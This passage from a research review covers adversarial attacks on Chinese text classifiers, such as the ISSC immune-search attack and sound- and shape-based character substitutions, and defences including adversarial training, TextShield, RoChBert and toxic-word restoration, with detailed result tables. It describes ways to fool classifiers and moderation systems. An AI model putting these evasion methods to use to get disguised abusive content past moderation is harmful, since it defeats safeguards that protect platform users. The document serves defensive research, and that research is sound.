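3. **Checking.** The attack sorts the texts by S, updates the best one and stops if it fools the victim.

Wang, Yang and colleagues use vaccination, which passes on many successful changes at once. An ordinary immune algorithm would replace the weaker half with fresh random texts, but they avoid this because a fresh text has only one changed word, which is rarely enough in later rounds.

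The penalty for similarity can change which text ranks first. Suppose text A has J = 0.60 and resembles 30 of the 40 texts, so ρ = 0.75 and S = 0.225. Text B has J = 0.45 but resembles only four, so ρ = 0.10 and S = 0.40. B ranks higher although A does more damage. With only two labels, B does not fool the classifier, but A already does, because the original label's probability for A is 0.40. The published pseudocode checks only the text with the highest S, so it could miss A and keep searching.

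The penalty has no effect on the initial population. Each text in it has one replacement, so any two differ in at most two words, and all 40 receive the same penalty.

### Results against five other attacks

Wang, Yang and colleagues tested ISSC on five datasets, covering news topics, three sets of reviews and OCNLI, a set of sentence pairs for entailment. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DistilBERT on all five, and a CNN and an LSTM on only the news and one set of reviews, which makes 24 combinations of dataset and model. The table shows averages, with changes counted in characters.

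| Attack | Success | Characters changed | Queries per text | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 69.07% | 19.21% | 76 | 2.8 |
| Genetic algorithm | 74.64% | 21.79% | 3,371 | 25.3 |
| Particle swarm | 89.85% | 27.01% | 2,931 | 244.9 |
| Argot | 94.68% | 14.88% | 221 | 7.0 |
| Liu, Cai and Qi | 95.01% | 17.93% | 164 | 56.6 |
| ISSC | 97.27% | 12.29% | 3,707 | 59.9 |

ISSC had the highest success rate, or tied for it, in all 24 combinations. But in 17 of them it led its closest rival by less than one percentage point, or fewer than five of the 500 texts sampled from each dataset. Several rivals already succeeded on more than 95% of texts, so a better search could raise the success rate only slightly. ISSC had a clearer advantage in the number of characters changed. It changed the fewest in 20 combinations, while Argot changed fewer in the four on OCNLI.

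To gain this advantage, ISSC used almost 23 times as many queries as the attack of Liu, Cai and Qi. The two attacks took about the same time per text on the researchers' computer, but the extra queries would matter against a commercial service that charges for each request or limits how many can be made.

The OCNLI results also provide evidence on entailment, unlike the misnamed "entailment" task of Liu, Cai and Qi. Their attack succeeded 96% to 97% of the time on OCNLI, and ISSC succeeded 96% to 98% of the time. The attacks changed only the premise, the sentence that may or may not entail the other. Even a small change to a premise can alter the correct answer, and Wang, Yang and colleagues did not ask readers whether the original labels still applied.

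They measured text quality automatically. ISSC's texts had the highest average BERTScore, which uses BERT to measure similarity in meaning. Its texts were also more predictable to GPT-2 than those of every other attack except BERT-Attack, which takes its replacements from a language model. As explained earlier, such scores are weak evidence of how a Chinese reader would see a swapped character.

ISSC had a larger lead when the attacker had to make the classifier output a particular wrong label. In two such tests on news topics with BERT, ISSC succeeded 80.89% and 78.81% of the time, compared with 76.92% and 74.05% for the attack of Liu, Cai and Qi. ISSC changed about 24% of the characters, while their attack changed 34%.

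The transfer test mentioned earlier took reviews altered to fool DistilBERT and ran them on five other models. ISSC's reviews reduced accuracy the most on all five, but the margin varied. ALBERT's accuracy fell to 77.04%, compared with 82.23% for the next best attack, while the LSTM's fell to 72.53%, almost the same as with the particle swarm attack.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 100 news texts from each of three attacks. The texts had all been created to fool BERT. GPT-4 misclassified 20 of the ISSC texts, 17 of the Argot texts and 16 of those from the attack of Liu, Cai and Qi. Differences this small could easily be chance. They do not report how GPT-4 labelled the original texts, so it may have made some of these mistakes without the attacks.

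### Does the gain come from the search or the replacements?

Wang, Yang and colleagues ran three searches against BERT with the same sound-shape replacements.

| Search | News: success | News: characters changed | Reviews: success | Reviews: characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ranking by deletion | 87.88% | 22.28% | 88.27% | 23.23% |
| Particle swarm | 87.01% | 18.10% | 89.55% | 17.30% |
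| Immune algorithm | 93.51% | 13.85% | 96.16% | 13.36% |

ISSC's lead comes from its search, but an adaptive search alone does not ensure a higher success rate. The particle swarm was about as successful as the fixed ranking, although it changed fewer characters. The immune algorithm might do even better with the replacements from Argot or from Liu, Cai and Qi, which outperformed the sound-shape code under a fixed ranking, but the researchers did not test this.

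Part of the gain may also come from the number of queries. Yoo and colleagues argue that a fair comparison of searches must use the same candidates and query budget, but this comparison controls only the candidates. The immune algorithm averaged 7,334 queries per news text against BERT. If each altered text took one query, 30 full rounds would need about 3,640, so the attack probably tests several replacements each time it mutates a text.

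Vaccination mainly reduces the number of queries ISSC needs. Without it, the success rate on news fell by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points across three models, but the attack against BERT needed 9,621 queries instead of 7,334. Wang, Yang and colleagues do not report a test without the similarity penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

In *Chinese Adversarial Examples Generation Based on Adaptive Beam Search Algorithm*, Xia and Zhang (2025) also combined a new search with a new way of choosing characters. Their attack reduced the accuracy of three kinds of classifier by at least 63.84 percentage points, and did so more efficiently than the attacks they compared it with. The reduction reflects both changes, so it doesn't show how much the search contributed.

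The source of replacements may matter more than how words are ranked for replacement when an attack can change only a little of the text. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested the composite attack of Liu, Cai and Qi against their own BERT model, and it succeeded on only 59.1% of shopping reviews, changing 17.5% of the text. Every perturbation rate they report is below 20%, so they probably set a limit. Under these conditions, a better word ranking raised CMAttack's success rate on the reviews from 60.4% to 63.7%, while an attack using only homophones succeeded on 34.1%.

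## Whether adversarial examples make Chinese classifiers more robust

Developers can try to correct the mistakes that successful attacks expose through adversarial training, which adds altered texts to a classifier's training data with the labels of the originals. For example, a phone review with 四机 ("four machine") in place of 死机 ("crash") is still a complaint, and a classifier trained on enough such texts may label it as one. Other defences give the classifier information about how characters sound and look, or restore the original characters before classification.

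### The loss in adversarial training

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. For a text x with the correct label y, the usual loss is

ℓ(θ; x, y) = −ln P(y | x; θ),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. BERT rated the phone review negative with a probability of 95%, which is a loss of 0.05. With 四机 in the review, the probability fell to 16% and the loss rose to 1.83. Training on the altered review therefore changes the parameters much more than training on the original.

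The simpler kind of adversarial training attacks a finished model once and adds the successful texts as a fixed batch. If D is the original training set and A is the batch, training minimises

Σ ℓ(θ; x, y) over all texts in D + Σ ℓ(θ; x′, y) over all texts in A.

The texts in A fooled the old parameters. After training, other substitutions may fool the new ones, and the batch does not contain them. A more demanding kind of adversarial training therefore generates new examples throughout. It minimises

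Σ max ℓ(θ; x′, y) over all texts in D,

where the maximum is over every altered version x′ of x that meets the attack's constraints. No program can check every version, so in practice it attacks the current model, updates the parameters and repeats.

This takes many queries. The immune-search attack ISSC needed an average of 3,707 per text, so attacking each of the 4,800 reviews in one of its training sets just once would take almost 18 million. The two main Chinese experiments used fixed batches.

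Both kinds of training assume that the original label still fits the altered text. When the masked language model turned the Volvo China Open into the "China Show", the attack counted as a success, but the new headline may no longer be sports news, and training the classifier to label it that way could mislead it. Examples that human readers rate as unfaithful are therefore likely to be poor training data.

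### Training on the attacks of Liu, Cai and Qi

Liu, Cai and Qi attacked their BERT review classifier with 1,000 texts from the training set and fine-tuned it on the successful adversarial examples. They trained for three epochs, or passes through the data, and mention an initial "clean" epoch, presumably on unaltered reviews. Then they attacked the new model. The table shows the attacks' success rates before and after training.

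| Attack | Without the similarity rule | Relative fall | With the similarity rule | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HowNet | 81.20 → 65.05% | 19.89% | 56.49 → 43.30% | 23.35% |
| Masked language model | 53.67 → 36.10% | 32.74% | 48.03 → 38.94% | 18.93% |
| Same sound | 74.14 → 40.83% | 44.93% | 49.57 → 35.86% | 27.66% |
| Similar shape | 43.21 → 30.51% | 29.39% | 31.02 → 15.72% | 49.32% |
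| All four (composite) | 96.00 → 77.75% | 19.01% | 87.50 → 60.34% | 31.04% |

All ten attack success rates fell, and by more than the choice of test texts could easily explain. Liu, Cai and Qi write in their introduction that training lowered attack success by up to 49.32%. That is the relative fall for shape substitution under the similarity rule, the weakest attack before training, whose success rate fell by 15.3 percentage points. The largest fall in percentage points was 33.3, for homophones without the similarity rule.

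Adversarial training helped, but the strongest attack still worked most of the time. Under the similarity rule, this composite attack changed the label of 60.34% of the reviews that the trained model had first classified correctly. If the model's clean accuracy stayed at 89.80%, it would classify about 36% of all reviews correctly under this attack, up from 11% before adversarial training.

It is unclear which attack supplied the training examples. In the text, Liu, Cai and Qi attribute the 49.32% to training on examples from the composite attack with the similarity rule. In the table's caption, they wrongly describe all the success rates as those of the composite attack, since the rates before training match those of the individual attacks. Most likely, they trained one model on composite examples, which would have included all four kinds of replacement, and then ran every attack on it.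 If they instead trained a separate model for each attack, they tested each model against the attack that had supplied its examples. Either way, they did not test a kind of attack that was missing from the training data.

They also do not report the trained model's clean accuracy, which makes the falls in attack success rate hard to interpret. The success rate counts only texts that the model labels correctly before the attack, so it will fall if the model starts to mislabel the most vulnerable reviews without any attack, even though the model has become worse.

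Liu, Cai and Qi also had no control model trained for as long on ordinary reviews. They started with a ready-made classifier they had downloaded, so training it on their own review data may have changed its behaviour even without adversarial examples. They write that adversarial training helped both of their models, but they give figures only for the review classifier, not the news classifier.

### A test with attacks absent from training

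Wang, Yang and colleagues fill some of these gaps. They trained BERT on 4,800 reviews from the shopping site JD. For each of six attacks, they then generated 500 adversarial examples, added them to the training set and trained the model again. They tested each retrained model against four attacks. The table gives success rates calculated by subtracting the falls they reported from the original rates. The last column is a reconstruction.

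| Source of the 500 examples | Argot | Genetic algorithm | BERT-Attack | ISSC | Correct before attack (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 96.22% | 68.70% | 30.88% | 97.06% | 476 |
| Argot | 45.21% | 30.62% | 22.08% | 62.50% | 480 |
| Genetic algorithm | 61.01% | 23.90% | 23.27% | 68.55% | 477 |
| Particle swarm | 54.58% | 47.71% | 26.04% | 67.29% | 480 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.55% | 63.19% | 33.19% | 94.26% | 470 |
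| Liu, Cai and Qi | 67.23% | 47.57% | 26.64% | 81.40% | 473 |
| ISSC | 51.78% | 28.30% | 21.59% | 61.43% | 477 |

Training a classifier on one attack's examples also protected it against other attacks. Training on Argot's examples lowered ISSC's success rate by 34.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 35.6 points from training on ISSC's own examples. Training on the genetic algorithm's examples, which use synonyms from a word embedding, lowered Argot's success rate by 35 points, although Argot's changes are mostly based on sound and shape.

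One possible explanation is that different attacks tend to change the same important words. A model trained on the altered texts may learn to rely less on any single word, whatever replaces it. Wang, Yang and colleagues did not test this.

The BERT-Attack row serves as a partial control. The model retrained on BERT-Attack's examples also had a second round of training with 500 extra texts, yet three attacks' success rates fell by less than six points, and BERT-Attack's own rose slightly. The large gains in the other rows therefore did not come from retraining or a larger training set alone. BERT-Attack's examples may have helped so little because its replacements often change the meaning, which makes the original label wrong. Argot and ISSC, whose examples helped most overall, mainly make changes based on sound and shape.

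The last column shows how adversarial training affected clean accuracy. Wang, Yang and colleagues do not report clean accuracy after training, but the four success rates in each row all correspond to whole numbers of texts out of a single total, such as 217, 147, 106 and 300 out of 480 in the Argot row. That total must be the number of texts the model classified correctly before the attack. It was 476 before adversarial training and ranges from 470 to 480 after, so accuracy on ordinary reviews hardly changed.

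Training on examples from the attack of Liu, Cai and Qi gave middling protection, with ISSC still succeeding 81.40% of the time. Even in the best case, ISSC succeeded 61.43% of the time, close to the 60.34% that the composite attack reached in the other experiment. All of these results come from one set of reviews and one model, and the study does not show how much they would vary if the training were repeated.

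### Adding sound and shape to the input

Adversarial training gives a classifier altered texts, but not the information that 四 sounds like 死. Liu, Zhang and colleagues supplied this kind of information directly by adding pinyin and visual features to a character-based CNN, but the features helped only a little. The pinyin features stopped about one in 15 of Argot's successful attacks by sound, and the visual features stopped about one in 33 of its successful attacks by shape.

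Liu, Zhang and colleagues did not test adversarial training against Argot. They argued that generating the examples takes too long and that the training has limited effect against unknown attacks. The results on JD reviews weaken the second reason, because training on Argot's examples also gave substantial protection against the genetic algorithm and ISSC.

### TextShield

*TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) achieved much larger gains by combining sound and shape features with a program that first removes the disguise. The program works like machine translation, but from disguised Chinese into plain Chinese. For example, it turns 堵搏 back into the similar-looking 赌博 ("gambling").

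To train the translator, Li, Du and colleagues automatically disguised ordinary texts, which gave them pairs of altered and original versions. Training minimises the average of

−ln p(original text | disguised text)

over all the pairs. They used two million pairs for each task, half of them from film comments and half from the posts to be classified.

The classifier then represents each character in the translated text in three ways. One representation reflects the characters that usually appear near it, another comes from an image network that processes a small picture of it, and the third comes from its pinyin. If the translator misses a disguised character, the classifier can still use its sound or shape.

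Li, Du and colleagues tested the system on detecting abusive posts and detecting pornographic posts. The dataset for each task had 10,000 harmful and 10,000 normal posts, averaging about 40 characters. They adapted an English attack, TextBugger, to make six kinds of edit: inserting meaningless signs, writing words in pinyin, splitting characters, using traditional characters, and replacing characters with look-alikes or homophones. The attack could make at most four changes and had to meet a similarity threshold. It could query the complete system, including the defence.

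| Defence added to a CNN | Abuse: clean accuracy | Abuse: attack success | Pornography: clean accuracy | Pornography: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 86.0% | 90% | 83.9% |
| Pycorrector, a spelling corrector | 84% | 83.0% | 88% | 82.3% |
| Sound and shape features | 87% | 62.2% | 89% | 59.5% |
| Translator | 87% | 37.5% | 89% | 42.8% |
| Translator and features | 88% | 21.9% | 89% | 23.6% |

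The translator helped more than the features, but using both worked best and had almost no effect on accuracy on unaltered posts. The ordinary spelling corrector barely reduced attack success. It also made the classifier worse on unaltered posts, because it sometimes "corrected" toxic words that were spelled as intended.

The features alone reduced attack success by about 24 points, far more than similar features did against Argot. The comparison is only rough, however, because this attack could make at most four changes to a text, while Argot could make more.

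Li, Du and colleagues also collected 2,000 abusive posts whose writers had disguised some of the words. The undefended CNN detected fewer than half of them, while the complete system detected more than 90%. This is good evidence that the defence works outside its own generated examples. The translator was weak on homophones, correcting fewer than 20% of these substitutions in the posts, compared with more than 60% of the inserted signs. The classifier could often detect such a post anyway, because restoring one or two disguised words may be enough.

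A defence should be tested against an attacker who can query it. In a further test, abusive posts that had fooled the undefended CNN fooled the complete system only 8.8% of the time, but the attack succeeded 21.9% of the time when it searched for weaknesses in the complete system.

### RoChBert

TextShield's classifiers were older, smaller networks. In *RoChBert*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) applied the same general idea to BERT without training a new language model from scratch. They built a graph of 7,707 characters, with 109,706 links between those that sound or look alike.

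An earlier version of the graph compared pictures of whole characters and missed some obviously similar pairs. For instance, 微 ("tiny") and 薇 (a plant name) share most of their strokes, but the component on top of 薇 pushes the rest down, so the pictures don't line up. RoChBert also compares stroke order, which reveals the shared part.

A program turns each character's position in the graph into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to characters that share many links. RoChBert combines these lists with BERT's output and keeps them fixed during training so that the model doesn't gradually replace the information about sound and shape with information about meaning.

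The other half of the method is a form of adversarial training that needs less computation. A greedy attack produces a series of partly altered texts before it finds one that changes the label. Adversarial training usually discards these intermediate texts, but RoChBert keeps them if the attack succeeds within a limit on the number of changes. The model still classifies them correctly, but with less confidence, so adding them to the training data lets it progress gradually from easy examples to hard ones.

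Keeping them also saves time. Zhang, Li and colleagues calculate that the number of successful attacks, n, needed to produce N extra training texts is

n ≥ N / (average text length × largest share of words changed).

Suppose a developer wants 9,600 extra texts, the average text has 60 words, and an attack may change 20% of the words in a text. Each attack can then supply up to 12 texts, so 800 successful attacks might be enough, whereas ordinary adversarial training would need 9,600.

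Zhang, Li and colleagues report that RoChBert lowered the success rate of attacks by 59.43% when changes were unlimited and by 39.33% when they were limited, and that it classified 93.30% of unaltered texts correctly. These results come from using the graph and the extra training texts together.

They also write that the method does not sacrifice accuracy on ordinary text. This holds for their review and news tasks, but not consistently for entailment. The table shows how accurately a standard BERT classifies ordinary text when trained with examples from three attacks. All three attacks replace characters with similar-sounding or similar-looking ones, but they differ in how they choose which words to change.

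| Training | ChnSentiCorp reviews | OCNLI entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 95.33% | 71.57% |
| RoChBert, examples from PWWS | 95.58% | 67.76% |
| RoChBert, examples from TextBugger | 95.83% | 67.34% |
| RoChBert, examples from a random attack | 95.92% | 70.25% |

On entailment, accuracy fell by about four points when the attack targeted important words and by only 1.3 points when it chose words at random. This is probably because even a small change to a sentence pair can make its original label wrong, so the model trains on mislabeled examples. A small change to a review is less likely to do this, because the review usually contains other signs of the writer's opinion.

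### Training on homophones for content moderation

In *Enhancing Chinese Offensive Language Detection with Homophonic Perturbation*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained models on sentences with substituted characters but did not search for the substitutions that fooled a particular model. They started with 10,000 sentences from COLD, a collection of Chinese comments labelled as offensive or not. They took replacements from the suggestions of Google's input software, which imitates the choices people see while typing.

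They used both pinyin typing and wubi, which is based on character structure, so not every replacement is a true homophone. They also rearranged some sentences and discarded those that a sentence encoder scored as too different from the original. People checked a sample of the remaining sentences and found that about 96% kept their meaning and tone.

The training set combined 25,726 ordinary comments with 7,000 altered ones. Wu, Ji and colleagues ran the model on an original sentence, then trained it to give the same output for the altered version. The next table shows F1 scores.

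| Model | Ordinary comments: before → after | Altered comments: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.785 → 0.793 | 0.771 → 0.804 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.641 → 0.829 | 0.618 → 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.679 → 0.848 | 0.653 → 0.876 |

"Before" means after training on COLD alone. Most of the Qwen models' large gains cannot come from greater robustness to homophones, because their scores on ordinary comments also rose sharply. The smaller Qwen model was a poor classifier before the new training, and the training mainly fixed that. The model had flagged nearly everything, so it caught 96.3% of the offensive ordinary comments, but fewer than half of the comments it flagged were offensive.

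BERT shows the effect on robustness more clearly. Its score on altered comments rose by 0.033, while its score on ordinary comments changed by less than the variation between training runs. However, the alterations had originally lowered BERT's score by only 0.014, so these fixed substitutions were a mild test. The training and test sentences also came from the same replacement dictionary, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of disguise.

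### Restoring the original characters

A moderator may also want to recover the original wording of a disguised comment. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that restores disguised insults without any training. The method needs a list of known toxic words and a graph that links characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tones. The graph also links sounds that speakers of some dialects confuse, such as n and l, or s and sh.

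The program first looks for any run of characters that could sound like a word on the list. It would match 辣鸡 (làjī, "spicy chicken") to 垃圾 (lājī, "rubbish"), a common insult. But it would also match 干净 (gānjìng, "clean") to 杠精 (gàngjīng, "troll"), although 干净 almost always just means "clean".

A language model then filters the matches. If X is the original sentence and X′ the sentence with the toxic word restored, the program makes the replacement only if

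ln P(X′) > ln P(X),

which means that the model considers the restored sentence more likely. Comparing whole sentences allows the model to use the words on both sides of the match, although it normally predicts each word only from those before it. The program makes the replacement with the largest gain first and then scores the remaining matches again, since one restored insult can make another more likely. A second version uses BERT, which predicts the characters of the matched word from the context on both sides.

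The filter greatly reduces the damage to innocent text but also misses more insults. The table shows the results on a collection of disguised comments with a list of 387 toxic words.

| Version | Characters wrongly changed (share of all characters) | Disguised characters correctly restored |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.74% | 77.83% |
| BERT filter | 0.29% | 54.50% |
| Large language model filter | 0.18% | 64.13% |

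In a 40-character comment, the unfiltered program would wrongly change an average of 7.5 characters. With the better filter, the average is 0.07, so at most about one comment in 14 would contain a wrong change.

Such mistakes are worse than a spelling corrector's because every word on the list is toxic. A false correction can put an insult into an innocent comment and cause a classifier to flag it. Ma, Yu and colleagues recommend that a person check every flagged text. They did not measure whether restoring the text improves classification.

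Their method restored text much better than large language models asked to do so directly. On whole sentences, it reached an F1 score of 70.0%, compared with 20.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 16.0% for GPT-4o. Using newer models inside the method did not improve the score. A version with Qwen3.5 scored 66.7%, below the 70.0% with the older Baichuan2.

The method is limited to moderation because it needs a list of words to look for. It would not restore 四机 to 死机 ("crash") in a phone review, since 死机 is not an insult. It also requires the disguise to have as many characters as the original, so it would miss contractions like 酱紫 for 这样子 ("like this"). Replacing the sound graph with a shape graph let it restore look-alike characters too, but it cannot yet handle split characters.

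### Can training cover all the variants?

Li, Du and colleagues argued in 2020 that adversarial training was poorly suited to Chinese. Chinese has more than 50,000 characters, and an attacker can disguise them in several ways, so any set of adversarial examples covers only a tiny part of the possibilities. They expected a retrained model to remain vulnerable to new disguises, but they did not test this because their experiments did not include an adversarially trained classifier.

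The later results on JD reviews count against the idea that a model must see every variant. Training on 500 examples from Argot, far too few to cover the possible substitutions, more than halved Argot's success rate and also protected against other attacks. The number of individual disguises is huge, but most of them use a few methods. Li, Du and colleagues' own survey of real disguised texts found that their six kinds of edit accounted for more than 98% of them.

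TextShield itself relies on training with generated variants, but it uses them to train its translator rather than the classifier. The translator learns from pairs of texts, so it can use film comments that nobody has labelled as abusive or harmless, whereas a classifier needs the right label for every example.

Li, Du and colleagues were right, however, that a retrained model would remain vulnerable. In both experiments with fixed batches, the strongest attack still succeeded about 60% of the time, because it could search for substitutions that the training had not covered. The studies described here did not try the obvious next step on Chinese text, which is to generate new examples throughout training.

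TextShield's better result, 22% to 24% compared with 60%, may not mean it is the stronger defence, because its attacker could make only four changes to a short post. ISSC changed an average of 27% of the characters in JD reviews before any adversarial training. To find out which defence is stronger, researchers would have to run the same attack, with the same limit on changes, against both.

For moderation, a recent large language model may be a better starting point than a BERT model with added defenses. In SinoGlyphBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview kept more than 90% of its correct decisions when characters in the text were altered. Adding pinyin to the prompt also helped the older models that Guo and colleagues tested. But neither test involved an attacker who could keep querying the model until an altered text fooled it.
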